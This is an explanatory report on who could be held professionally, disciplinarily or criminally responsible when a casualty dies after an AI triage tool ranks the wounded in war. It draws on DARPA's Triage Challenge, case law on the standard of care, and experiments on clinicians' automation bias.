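# Professional, disciplinary and criminal responsibility for deaths after algorithmic triage in war

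## What is algorithmic triage, and what kinds of responsibility can follow a death?

Triage means deciding which casualties to treat or evacuate first when there are too few people to help everyone at once. In algorithmic triage, a software tool does part of this sorting. It ranks or labels casualties using sensor readings, images or manually entered data. In the military systems now under development, the tool only advises, and a medic decides whether to follow the advice. "Medic" here means anyone giving care in the field, from an enlisted combat medic to a military doctor, and "override" means a medic's decision to depart from the tool's ranking.

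Algorithmic triage tools will sometimes be wrong, and so will medics who override them. When a soldier dies who might have lived if casualties had been ranked differently, someone is likely to ask who is responsible. A licensing board, a commander, a criminal court or a war crimes tribunal could take up that question, and they would not all apply the same standard.

### Triage categories

NATO forces commonly sort casualties into four categories. Immediate casualties will probably die without prompt treatment and probably live with it. Delayed casualties need surgery or other serious care but can wait some hours. Minimal casualties can look after themselves or each other for now. Expectant casualties are alive but are not expected to survive, given their injuries and the resources available. They get pain relief if there is any to spare, and the medic returns to them if time and supplies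 allow.

The expectant category depends on resources as much as on wounds. A soldier with burns over most of his body may be expectant on a hillside with one medic but immediate near a well-staffed hospital. Categories also change with time, since a delayed casualty who keeps bleeding becomes an immediate one. Any ranking can therefore be wrong if the patient has not been examined recently.

A competition that the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research agency, concluded in November 2026 shows what happens when a machine can apply these judgements. DARPA's *Systems Competition Rules* (2026) contain five labels for a first pass over the wounded. A casualty is urgent for haemorrhage if he needs help within five minutes, and urgent for airway trouble if he needs it within ten. He is non-urgent if he should survive at least 25 minutes without help, with one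 label for people who can stand or walk and another for those who cannot. The fifth label is deceased.

The contest has no expectant label. That is sensible enough when the aim is to find people quickly, but it has an odd effect on the separate ranking for evacuation, which gives top priority to anyone who is unresponsive but alive. That includes an unresponsive soldier who is still breathing but has an unsurvivable head wound. A surgeon with one helicopter might label the same soldier expectant and evacuate someone else instead, overriding a machine that had applied its definitions correctly.

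Hidden bleeding causes more trouble. Under DARPA's definitions, severe haemorrhage means active bleeding outside the body, or blood on the clothes or skin of at least four body regions. Someone bleeding into his abdomen under unbroken skin shows neither, so he counts as non-urgent, whatever his heart rate, unless he is also struggling to breathe. The criteria can even miss confusion, a classic sign of blood loss. The second evacuation priority requires both speech and movement to be abnormal, while the third requires both to be normal, so a man who talks nonsense but moves his limbs when asked fits neither.

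These definitions exist to score software against actors and manikins, and nobody offers them as clinical doctrine. But a team that wants to win has every reason to build towards them. The underlying difficulty also exists outside DARPA, because a camera records the outside of a patient and the fatal injury may be internal.

### From readings to a ranking

A triage tool first needs measurements of the casualty. *DARPA Triage Challenge*, a briefing by Pamplin, the physician who managed the programme, lists the competitors' methods. Colour cameras can detect the slight change in skin colour with each heartbeat. Radar and infrared cameras detect the small movements of breathing. Machine-vision software finds people and classifies their posture. Some teams questioned casualties through loudspeakers and microphones mounted on robots, then used language models to analyse the replies.

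The software then turns these measurements into a label or a score. It can apply written rules, such as DARPA's rule that more than 35 breaths a minute counts as respiratory distress. A medic who knows the rule can check it against the patient. The software can also use a statistical model, fitted to the records of earlier patients, to estimate the probability that the new patient will need, say, a transfusion. The medic may have little idea which readings produced that number. Casualties can then be ranked by label or probability.

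The data half of the DARPA contest tested predictions on real trauma patients, with 6,061 cases in its second year. Teams had to use the first few minutes of data to predict which patients would need life-saving interventions up to four hours after reaching hospital. Pamplin reports the 2025 results as balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of patients needing an intervention whom the software flagged and the share of patients not needing one whom it did not flag. Guessing scores 50%. An algorithm that missed one in five of the patients who needed an intervention and wrongly flagged one in five of the rest would score 80%.

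Of the nine teams that competed, three passed 70% at predicting the need for bleeding control from vital signs alone, and none passed 80%. With a fuller hospital record, including injury details, laboratory results and medications, one team passed 80%. These figures are more than a year old, and the 2026 finalists may well have improved on them. The comparison is still useful because a medic in the field has vital signs but no laboratory results.

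### How far the systems are from the field

The DARPA Triage Challenge ended in November 2026 at Disaster City, a training site in Texas. DARPA lists RoboScout, a University of Maryland team, as the winner of the $1.5 million grand prize for autonomous platforms, and a team called DART as second, with $500,000. A team called Disruptors won the $1 million prize for prediction from patient data. DARPA's *Three Years, Three Events* shows RoboScout in third place in 2024 and second in 2025. According to the University of Maryland's *RoboScout DTC* page, the team merges streams of sensor data from drones and ground robots into one real-time assessment. *DARPA Triage Challenge, vince RoboScout con droni e robot Spot* (Violante, 2026) describes the final scenario as a tornado that had just struck an open-air market, with 54 simulated casualties, some trapped in collapsed buildings and cellars. RoboScout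 sent in custom-built drones and three four-legged Spot robots.

DARPA describes the grand prize as going to the team with the most lives saved when machines and medics worked together, but casualties whom medics treated before they "died" made up only 20% of the score. The machines' speed and accuracy in locating casualties and giving them a first label counted for 50%, and evacuation choices for 30%, with a bonus for running autonomously. The prize therefore mostly rewarded good information, on the reasonable but separate assumption that medics would use it well.

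The bar for the smaller prizes was also modest. To win the one for rapid triage, a team needed 60% accuracy in first-pass labels. Among eight casualties, that would mean about three wrong labels. This was a minimum for winning money and no estimate of how the best teams performed, but it gives some idea of what the organisers thought worth rewarding in 2026. (DARPA also runs a programme called In the Moment, on whether people delegate more readily to software aligned with their own judgement.)

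Britain's closest counterpart is a drone project called ATRACT, which several universities run with public research money and with UK Defence Medicine as a stakeholder. *An AI ethics framework for a trustworthy autonomous drone system* (Lee, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) describes a drone designed to locate injured soldiers by thermal and visual imaging and collect their vital signs. Algorithms estimate how badly each soldier is hurt, and the system sends the results to the medic on the ground and to medical teams at a command post. The medic makes the final decision about priority and treatment. The system had not reached its testing phase when the paper appeared in February 2026, and the team says this version will not be deployed.

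The most important point about ATRACT for this report is that Lee and colleagues write that responsibility for triage decisions remains with a suitably qualified medical person. They also expect users to be able to explain how and why they acted on the drone's recommendations. The project team has thus decided where it wants responsibility to lie before any trial has shown how much a medic under fire can check. Lee and colleagues acknowledge the danger of over-reliance. To defend against enemies who fake orders to the drone, they also propose casualty priority rules that no instruction can override. It is rather unclear how such rules would fit with a medic's freedom to adapt the recommendations.

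Two other tools are closer to ordinary soldiers, though they are not quite triage tools. *AI戰場醫療新突破* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report from September, describes ALICE, an app that runs on Google's Gemini. The Ukrainian trauma surgeon Roman Kuziv leads its development. The user photographs a wound and answers questions, and the app gives guidance from Tactical Combat Casualty Care, the standard military protocol for first aid under fire. It has one mode for medics and another for everyone else. Ukrainian medics are testing it in the field.

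FieldCare GPT, from the University of Pittsburgh, is an experimental chatbot that works without a network connection, so that its signals cannot reveal the user's position. A soldier types or dictates a description of the injury and gets step-by-step instructions with links to the military manuals they are based on. According to BriefTea's *New AI tools help troops treat battlefield wounds alone*, a digest of a Business Insider article, it runs on a laptop. Both apps help users treat one casualty at a time and do not rank casualties by priority. They matter here because their users may have no medical training, and what counts as reasonable care depends on training.

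As of December 2026, no prosecution, court-martial or licensing case over a triage tool is publicly known anywhere, which is unsurprising because few such tools have moved beyond testing. Any account of who would answer for a death must therefore be based on existing law and related cases, such as ordinary medical errors and other failures of military duty.

### Four routes to individual responsibility

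There are four main ways in which an individual can come to answer for a death after triage.

| Route | Who decides | Standard of proof | Typical sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional | A licensing board or medical tribunal; inside the forces, the authority that grants permission to practise | Balance of probabilities in Britain and many US states; clear and convincing evidence in other states | Warning, conditions on practice, suspension, loss of licence |
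| Military-disciplinary | A commander for minor matters, a court-martial for serious ones | Beyond reasonable doubt at a court-martial; for a US commander's own punishments, it varies by service | Reprimand, loss of rank or pay; after a court-martial, also confinement and discharge |
| Domestic criminal | A judge or jury, or a court-martial | Beyond reasonable doubt | Imprisonment, fines |
| International criminal | A national court, a court-martial or the International Criminal Court | Beyond reasonable doubt | Imprisonment, at the International Criminal Court for up to 30 years or for life |

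A tribunal that applies the balance of probabilities need only find it more likely than not that a doctor failed to examine a patient properly, whereas a criminal court must acquit even if it is nearly sure of guilt. A doctor can therefore lose a licence over conduct for which no jury would convict.

The routes also have different purposes. A licensing body assesses whether a person is safe to practise, and it can act even where nobody has died. Military discipline protects the performance of duty. Its most relevant offence is dereliction of duty, which means failing to perform a duty, wilfully or by neglect, or performing it with culpable inefficiency. Domestic homicide law is about causing a death, so a prosecutor must link the medic's conduct to a particular person's death. International criminal law covers a narrower field, chiefly war crimes. Under its doctrine of command responsibility,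 a superior can also be criminally liable for failing to prevent or punish crimes by subordinates.

In practice the routes overlap. The Uniform Code of Military Justice (UCMJ), the criminal code for members of the US armed forces, contains both dereliction of duty and manslaughter, so one court-martial can try a medic for both. A conviction may then lead a licensing board to open its own case. The routes also depend on rank and training. A military doctor can face all four. An enlisted combat medic usually has no doctor's licence to lose, but he may hold a certificate that his service or a civilian body can withdraw.

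All four concern individuals. Claims for money against a state or a manufacturer follow rules of their own.

### The ladder of fault

Whether any of these routes leads to a finding of responsibility depends largely on how badly the person behaved and on their state of mind. Lawyers distinguish degrees of fault, which can be ranked by seriousness, though legal systems draw the lines between them in somewhat different places.

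The lowest level is no fault, where the medic took the care that the situation allowed and accepted a ranking that seemed sound but was wrong. A bad outcome does not by itself prove that the medic was at fault.

Simple negligence is a failure to take the care that a reasonably prudent person would take. In medicine, this is judged by the standard of care, which is what a reasonably careful practitioner with the same training would do in the same circumstances. Those circumstances matter greatly in war. Lee and colleagues remark that losing five casualties out of ten might count as poor performance in a fairly calm setting, while saving one out of ten under enemy gunfire might count as success. A medic who has time to look at a man lying in plain view, and nothing to prevent it, but never looks up from the tablet is a likely candidate for simple negligence.

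Gross negligence is a departure from due care so serious that the law treats it as criminal. US military law uses the term "culpable negligence". For example, two soldiers might shout to a medic that a man has stopped making sense and is turning grey, and the medic, who could reach him in seconds, might carry on down the list without looking. No formula separates simple negligence from gross negligence, so a court has to judge, usually with the help of expert witnesses.

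Recklessness means consciously taking an unjustified risk, whereas negligence does not require awareness of the risk. A reckless medic realises that a wounded man may be bleeding internally, sees that checking would be easy, and leaves him anyway. Recklessness is harder to prove than negligence because the evidence must show what the medic was thinking during a few busy minutes.

Knowledge, as a degree of fault, means awareness that death will follow in the ordinary course of events. Intent means acting, or failing to act, in order to cause the death. "Wilful", a word that appears in many military and international offences, means done with intent, but some courts and treaties also count recklessness. Including recklessness can matter a great deal, because a medic who trusts a machine too much may be careless or even reckless but will hardly ever want the patient to die.

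Triage complicates the higher levels of fault. A medic who labels someone expectant and moves on often knows that the person will die. In most other settings, knowingly leaving a patient to die would look like very serious wrongdoing, but in triage it may be exactly what training requires, because the same ten minutes can save somebody else. Responsibility therefore depends on both the medic's state of mind and whether medical need and the shortage of staff and supplies justified the choice. A machine's ranking bears on both, and it may be part of the medic's reason for thinking the choice justified. If the ranking was wrong, that reason was bad, but relying on the ranking may or may not have been reasonable.

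### The worked case

In an invented case, a medic has eight casualties and a tablet that ranks them for treatment. The tablet ranks a soldier with hidden abdominal bleeding sixth. The medic treats the casualties in the ranked order, and the soldier dies before the medic reaches him. The case comes in five versions.

- Version 1: Nothing visible contradicted the ranking.
- Version 2: The soldier was pale and confused, and his pulse was rising.
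- Version 3: A standing order told medics to follow the ranking.
- Version 4: The tool ranked the soldier first, and the medic overrode it and treated others before him.
- Version 5: The soldier was a captured enemy, and someone had set the tool to favour the medic's own unit.

Software built on DARPA's first-pass definitions could give this soldier a low priority while working as its makers intended, because he has no visible bleeding. In Version 2, a person could see that something was wrong. Pallor, confusion and a rising pulse together suggest that a patient is losing blood somewhere, and combat medics learn to look for these signs.

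Versions 3 and 5 involve other people, because someone issued the order in Version 3 and someone chose the setting in Version 5, possibly months earlier and far from the casualties. The setting in Version 5 also conflicts with a rule of the Geneva Conventions that only urgent medical reasons may decide the order of treatment. Version 4 shows that overriding the machine is not always the safe choice, even for a conscientious medic in doubt. In that version, the medic overrode a correct recommendation and the soldier died.

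In every version, it is unknown whether the soldier would have lived had the medic treated him first. A medic can put a tourniquet on a leg but cannot press on a torn vessel inside the abdomen. Had he been first on the list, the soldier would have received blood, if there was any, and an earlier evacuation to a surgeon, which might have saved him. A licensing board could find fault without knowing whether he would have lived, but a homicide prosecutor would have to prove that the medic's conduct caused the death.

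## How much checking of the machine can be expected of a medic?

When a tool has ranked the casualties, the standard of care mostly concerns how much a medic should check. It depends on whether a careful medic would have looked at the patient before accepting the ranking, and whether looking would have revealed anything. Recklessness also depends partly on what a careful medic would have done, because a risk that such a medic would have taken is hard to call unjustified.

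### A standard that moves with the circumstances

Most of the law on the standard of care comes from civil claims over hospital treatment, and disciplinary panels and criminal courts borrow from it. In *Bolam v Friern Hospital* (1957), an English judge told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if he follows a practice that a responsible body of doctors accepts as proper. The House of Lords added in *Bolitho* (1997) that the practice must also withstand logical analysis. American courts also rely on expert witnesses from the defendant's field. These tests leave room for disagreement, so if half of experienced trauma medics would have treated a chest wound before a shattered leg and the other half would have done the reverse, neither choice is negligent.

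The standard depends on training, so a surgeon may be at fault for missing a rigid abdomen where an enlisted medic with a few months' instruction would not be. English law bases the standard on the post and makes no allowance for a beginner's inexperience in it. The Court of Appeal applied this rule in *Wilsher v Essex Area Health Authority* (1986), about a premature baby who received too much oxygen. It still cleared the junior doctor because he had asked a senior colleague to check his work, but it found the senior at fault for missing the mistake. A medic working alone with a tablet may have no senior colleague to ask.

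In *Wilsher*, Lord Justice Mustill also considered what a witness had called "battle conditions". He said that when an emergency forces someone to do too many things at once, a court should not lightly treat one mistake as negligence. He was talking about a hospital, but the point is stronger for a medic treating casualties in combat.

Danger, scarcity and time pressure each reduce how much a medic has to check. A medic under fire need not leave cover to feel a pulse. Checking eight casualties for ten seconds each takes eighty seconds, plus the time to move between them. If one of them is bleeding from the thigh and has about five minutes, DARPA's cut-off for urgent haemorrhage, the medic should stop that bleeding before checking the others. More checking can be expected once the shooting stops, and a medic who had twenty quiet minutes cannot use the chaos of the first two to excuse a missed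 check.

### Could the ranking become the standard?

Written protocols and clinical guidelines are often the best evidence of what careful practitioners do, but following or departing from one does not by itself prove whether a medic took proper care. Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence states that its guidelines do not override a clinician's responsibility to decide what suits the individual patient. Under the Tactical Combat Casualty Care guidelines, a medic should suspect shock from blood loss if a casualty has a weak or absent pulse at the wrist, or an altered mental state without a head injury, and a medic who ignored those signs would have to explain why.

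Experts debate a protocol before medics learn it, and a medic can see whether its conditions hold. A tool's ranking, by contrast, is a conclusion about particular casualties, based on whatever the sensors detected some minutes earlier. The medic may also have evidence that the software never received, such as a soldier shouting that his friend has stopped making sense.

Custom could still give the ranking legal weight. If an army trains all its medics to work down the list, expert witnesses will testify that careful medics do so. But custom is not conclusive. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US appeals court held tug owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no reliable radios to receive weather warnings, even though most tugs of the time had none. By the same reasoning, a court could find that a whole corps of medics had become careless. The case would equally support a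 complaint that a medic had ignored a valuable device.

Medics would have a better reason to defer to a tool if casualties did better when medics followed it than when they sorted alone. Refusing to consult it would then start to look careless. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a civilian experiment on time-critical medical events, found that clinicians were more likely to decide correctly with AI information and recommendations than with no AI support, although some of the recommendations were wrong. There is not yet comparable evidence for battlefield triage tools, and the DARPA contest mostly scored labels and predictions.

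Checking is also difficult because triage often has no single correct order. In *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*, Hu, Ray and colleagues (2024) drew on interviews with triage experts to identify attributes that shape such decisions, including "protocol focus", the tendency to keep to a rule even when that seems to waste time or effort. They assume that experts often disagree. If they do, a ranking is one reasonable order among several under the *Bolam* test.

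Civilian emergency departments offer a plausible model. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* evaluates software that estimates each patient's risk from vital signs, age, complaint and medical history, and recommends a triage level within seconds. The nurse may assign a different level. In war, too, the software's ranking would probably become the default. A medic would need a reason to depart from it, though one as short as "he was grey and talking nonsense" could be enough. The medic would also need a reason for following the ranking despite such signs. Much would depend on record-keeping, because agreeing with the software is easier when medics must explain every override but don't have to explain accepting its recommendation.

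### How often clinicians accept wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence, or to stop looking for such evidence. It can lead people to act on wrong advice (an error of commission) or to overlook a problem because the machine gave no alert (an error of omission).

A randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 tested whether flawed AI advice misleads doctors who have been trained to evaluate it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that 44 doctors diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes, after completing a 20-hour course that included the critical evaluation of AI output. Half could consult unaltered recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and the other half could consult recommendations in which the researchers had planted errors for three of the six cases. Diagnostic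 scores averaged 84.9% with the unaltered advice and 73.3% with the flawed advice, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. Consulting the AI was optional, but about 70% of the doctors in each group did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

If the planted errors worsened performance only in the three cases that contained them, the loss in those cases was about 28 points. However, the trial had no group without AI, so it shows that wrong advice is worse than right advice but not whether the doctors would have done better alone.

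A pilot study published in October 2026 found even more deference. Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, asked 68 clinicians, 59 of them nurses, to accept or reject recommendations on 21 short cases. Eleven of the recommendations were deliberately wrong. Participants accepted half of the wrong recommendations (374 of 748), even though on average they reported trusting them less than the correct ones. They also rejected about one in six of the correct recommendations. After each case they learned whether the recommendation had been right, so they had ample evidence that the machine was wrong about half the time. However, the participants came from an online panel, and the researchers did not verify their credentials.

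Doctors did much better in a simulated intensive care ward. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) had 38 intensive care doctors each treat six simulated patients with sepsis. The doctors chose doses of fluid and a blood-pressure drug, then saw an AI recommendation, which was dangerously high or low in two of the six cases. They said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations, or 92% if requests for a senior opinion are included. They also said they would stop 29% of the safe ones. However, they were under no time pressure, and an extreme dose is easier to spot than a casualty wrongly placed sixth on a triage list.

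Part of the difference may come from when participants saw the machine's recommendation. Festor's doctors had examined the patient and chosen their own doses before they saw it, whereas Choudhury's participants saw the case and the recommendation on the same screen. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but the medic in the worked case is probably worse placed to check the machine than Festor's doctors were, because he may see the ranking before he has examined anybody.

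Less experienced people also seem to defer more to the machine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced readers' share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and very experienced readers' share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, which a good triage tool would also build by being right. In radiography, *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* reports that wrong feedback cut accuracy by 4.8 points among all participants and by 9.6 among students. A newly qualified combat medic may be closer to the students, although instructors will have drilled him in the signs of shock.

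### Ten seconds to decide

Experiments on soldiers who get wrong machine advice under time pressure are rare, and the best one concerns aircraft. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) tested 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. Cadets had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile, then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. When the picture contained enough information to check the advice, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% in a civilian sample of similar age and education. Those percentages include trials in which the advice was right. For trials with wrong advice only, the statistical model gives 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians.

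Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of trials, which looks too high. The figure is based on 516 trials, about as many as the easier rounds would have produced with AI advice of any kind. Kahn and colleagues therefore probably counted some cadets as rejecting advice when they were already right and had nothing to change.

The harder rounds, in which one of the three features that distinguish the aircraft was completely obscured, are more relevant to hidden bleeding. Kahn and colleagues left these rounds out of their measure of automation bias because a cadet could not verify the advice by looking. That seems right, and the same reasoning should protect a medic who follows a ranking he cannot test. Cadets always gave their own answer before any advice arrived, so the experiment could not measure errors of omission, such as a medic never walking over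 to the sixth casualty.

The evidence on time pressure is limited. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and two weeks later with AI help. Half of the images had a time limit. In about 7% of the assisted estimates, an expert dropped a correct assessment and followed wrong advice. The time limit did not make this more frequent, but it seems to have made the resulting errors larger. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024), an earlier paper on the experiment, reports an average error in such cases of 19.42 without the limit and 27.79 with it, though there were only 38 cases in total.

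*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* found that random AI feedback reduced accuracy by about 20% in two simulated threat-identification experiments. People can therefore defer to an AI even when its advice is poor.

### Warnings, explanations and training

There is some evidence that warnings help. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants classified tissue samples with a biased AI, and a warning reduced how much of its bias they adopted. Kahn's cadets were also influenced by what they heard about their adviser, changing their answer 8.5% of the time when told it had undergone extensive testing and 4.6% when told it was still in testing. Neither result shows whether a warning given on a training course would still work months later on a tired medic.

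Explanations of an AI system's advice have a mixed record. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a 2026 review, found that they often raised clinicians' trust in effective systems and lowered it in error-prone ones, but sometimes made clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice. DHInsights (2026) describes a study of primary care doctors and laypeople diagnosing skin lesions, in which explanations could do more harm than good in some situations.

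*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) looks more closely at how an explanation can mislead. When 46 physicians in dermatology used a language model that cited its sources, their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. In 48 decisions, the physician's initial answer was right and the model's was wrong, through its own errors rather than planted ones. Physicians kept their answer in 23 of the 25 decisions where they saw no support for the model's answer in its citations, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought a citation supported it. The numbers are small, and the two groups were divided by the physicians' own impressions, so this is weaker evidence than a randomised comparison.

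The doctors in Festor's study did not spend more time looking at the explanations when the advice was unsafe. Eye-tracking data from 19 of them also showed that they did not look more at the monitor or chart. The doctors seem to have relied on what they already knew to reject unsafe doses.

An explanation may help more if it points to something the user can check. *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* reports such an effect in chest X-ray reading. Unlike a probability alone, "no visible bleeding, pulse 84 at 14:05" on a triage tablet would give the medic two things to check and show him how old the reading was.

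Both groups in the Pakistan trial had taken 20 hours of training, so the trial shows only that this training did not remove the problem. West Point cadets did better than civilians, but they had also been more accurate in the practice rounds (77% against 52%) and took the test in 2025, three years after the civilians. Kahn and colleagues say they cannot prove that training made the difference.

### What In the Moment found

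DARPA's In the Moment programme studied trust in algorithms for decisions on which, as DARPA put it in 2023, trusted decision-makers disagree and no correct answer exists. Advice on such decisions could not be plainly wrong. *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program* (Turek, 2024) defines trust as a person's willingness to delegate such a decision to an algorithm. The programme aimed to measure a medic's priorities, give an AI the same ones, and see whether the medic trusted it more.

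McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, measured four attributes:

- merit focus, or how far someone ranks patients by their moral responsibility for the situation
- affiliation focus, or how far someone favours patients from his own military unit (the law of war limits how far a medic may act on this)
- personal safety, or how much weight someone gives to his own safety during triage
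- search or stay, or how far someone prefers looking for more casualties to treating the ones he has

The researchers recruited 75 people from the Virginia Air National Guard and the Army's 25th Infantry Division and analysed data from 64. Fifty-two of the 75 were combat medics, and the others were mainly nurses, paramedics, emergency medical technicians and physician assistants. Participants first made triage decisions that revealed their priorities. They then saw decisions from three AI systems and rated their trust in each. One system was set to match the participant's priorities, one was set to differ from them, and a baseline system had no such setting.

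People trusted the AI slightly more when its decisions resembled their own. The correlation between alignment and trust was .22 when the AI matched one attribute and .23 when it matched several. The link is statistically reliable, but alignment accounts for only about 5% of the variation in trust. McVay and colleagues also report that the initial assessment predicted how participants behaved in a virtual-reality version, including the order in which they treated casualties.

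The most quotable result is that participants chose the aligned AI over the baseline AI in 85% of decisions about delegation. This does not show that medics would hand their own decisions to a machine. The choice was forced and both options were machines, so nobody could answer "neither, I will decide". A medic who distrusted both would still have had to pick one, and would presumably have picked the one that thought more like him. (Confusingly, Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026), by one of the programme's contractors, gives 85% as DARPA's target for the share of human decisions that people delegate to AI, up from 60% in the first phase. That is an ambition and a different quantity.)

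An AI can match a medic's priorities and still be medically unsound. *ALIGN* (Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that injures a thief and, less seriously, a person who tried to stop him. A baseline model ranked the thief first for treatment, but a model set to reward moral merit ranked the other person first. A medic with the same sense of justice might well trust the second model more, but would have no better defence if the thief died.

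Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) used DARPA's methods in trials at Colchester and Brize Norton in October 2025. Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield* lists merit and affiliation among the factors, along with a patient's potential quality and quantity of life. Participants worked through simulated mass-casualty scenarios on a desktop and in virtual reality. They then reviewed the responses of a "medic", which they learned only afterwards was an AI, and decided whether they would trust it enough to delegate to it.

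The concealment makes scientific sense because it separates the effect of shared priorities from people's feelings about machines. But the answers concern trust in a supposed colleague, whereas a medic with a tablet knows he is using software. Dstl gave no results when it described the trials in March 2026, and UK Defence Journal's *AI tested to support battlefield medical decisions* reported that the analysis was still under way.

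### What the medic could have checked

In the first two versions of the worked case, the tablet wrongly ranks the bleeding soldier sixth of eight. The two versions differ in what a quick check would have found.

| Check | What it takes | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask him a question | A few seconds | Sensible answer | Confused answer |
| Look at his skin | A glance, in decent light | Nothing unusual | Pale |
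| Feel his pulse at the wrist | About ten seconds | No clear warning | Probably fast |
| Compare his pulse with an earlier one | An earlier reading or a second visit | No clear change | Rising |
| See blood inside the abdomen | Ultrasound, a hospital scan or surgery | Not possible by eye | Not possible by eye |

A quick examination in Version 1 would probably have confirmed the wrong ranking. *Experimental evaluation of a real-time implementation of compensatory reserve measurement* explains that when a person starts to lose blood, the body narrows its blood vessels and speeds up the heart to keep blood flowing to vital organs, which can make heart rate, blood pressure and mental state unreliable signs of early shock. A medic who looked and found nothing was not negligent, and one who never looked may have been careless, but looking would probably not have told him more.

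The wait complicates Version 1. The soldier is sixth in line, and a man who looks well at 14:05 may be grey by 14:25. A careful medic glances back between treatments if he can, or asks the lightly wounded to shout if someone stops talking. If warning signs appeared while the medic had a free moment and he did not look, he is in the same position as the medic in Version 2.

In Version 2 the signs were present, and the medic could have found the most useful one by asking a single question. *Factors affecting the accuracy of prehospital triage application and prehospital scene time* found that signs of this kind, namely abnormal pulse, blood pressure and responsiveness, affected how clinicians used a standard sorting algorithm in simulated mass-casualty exercises. A medic who noticed the signs and still kept to the list would therefore need a good reason, for instance that the five people ahead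 of this casualty were in equal danger. Failing to notice them would be excusable if the medic was using both hands to stop someone else's bleeding.

A medic's lawyer might cite the experiments in which clinicians at a desk accepted half of the wrong recommendations put to them, and argue that a medic in the field was not careless for accepting one. This argument is weak against a finding of simple negligence, because the standard of care concerns what careful practitioners do, and a common mistake can still be careless. It is stronger against a charge of gross negligence, because deferring to a machine looks very much like an ordinary lapse.

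## Can following the machine cost a medic a licence or the right to practise?

Many of the people most likely to carry a triage tablet have no licence for a licensing board to take away.

### Who has a licence to lose

Federal law requires members of the US armed forces to hold a current licence before they provide health care independently as professionals. A military doctor gets one from a state medical board and can then work at military facilities anywhere. (In a law of December 2025, reproduced by CustomsMobile, Congress gave the Secretary of Defense 180 days to review whether everyone practising independently at the department's facilities meets this rule.) The doctor also needs clinical privileges, which are permission to provide particular kinds of care, granted by a designated military official called the privileging authority. The forces can withdraw these privileges, but only the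 state can revoke the licence.

Enlisted medics usually have neither a licence nor a right to practise of their own. Army combat medics normally hold a certificate from the National Registry of Emergency Medical Technicians, a civilian body, and treat patients under a physician's authority. The Navy Bureau of Medicine and Surgery's *Medical Quality Assurance Program and Clinical Quality Management Program* (2026) explicitly covers unlicensed corpsmen, the Navy's enlisted medics, and allows a licensed provider to supervise them "directly or indirectly".

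In Britain, military doctors must register with the General Medical Council (GMC), nurses with the Nursing and Midwifery Council, and paramedics with the Health and Care Professions Council. Combat medical technicians, the British Army's nearest equivalent to US combat medics, have no statutory register of their own. A technician who is also registered as a paramedic can lose that registration. For other technicians, the Army decides whether they may continue treating patients.

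| Practitioner | Permission to practise | Who can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|
| US military doctor | State licence and clinical privileges | State medical board for the licence; privileging authority for the privileges |
| US Army combat medic | Usually a technician's certificate, plus Army authorisation | National Registry for the certificate; the Army for the rest |
| US Navy corpsman | Navy authorisation under a licensed provider | The Navy |
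| British military doctor | GMC registration and licence | A medical practitioners tribunal |
| British military nurse or paramedic | Registration with a professional council | That council's own panels |
| British combat medical technician | Army authorisation | The Army |

When an unlicensed medic follows a bad ranking, a licensing board can act only against the doctor who supervised him, wrote his protocols or approved the tool. The Defense Health Agency, which runs the US military's hospitals, has a similar explicit rule for trainees. Under its *Clinical Quality Management in the Military Health System, Volume 3* (2019), when a trainee's substandard care contributes to a death, the military normally reports the supervising clinician instead of the trainee. It reports the trainee instead only if the supervisor clearly met all reasonable standards of supervision and could not reasonably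 have foreseen the mistake.

That rule does not extend to a qualified combat medic, who has finished formal training. It is still a sensible guide to when a supervisor is at fault, and it weakens the position of a supervisor who gives a novice a triage tablet. After so many experiments on automation bias, the supervisor can hardly claim that nobody could have foreseen the novice trusting the tablet too much.

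Under the GMC's narrower guidance on delegation, a doctor is responsible for the decision to delegate and for the steps he took to keep patients safe, but not for what his colleague then decides. A supervisor can therefore be disciplined only if he did something wrong himself, such as approving a tool without asking how often it misses internal bleeding. If he supervised properly and the unregistered medic was careless, the professional regulators cannot discipline either of them.

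### From a death to the data bank

The National Practitioner Data Bank is a federal record of malpractice payments and adverse actions against health workers. Licensing boards and hospitals consult it, so an entry can affect a doctor's career long after he leaves the forces.

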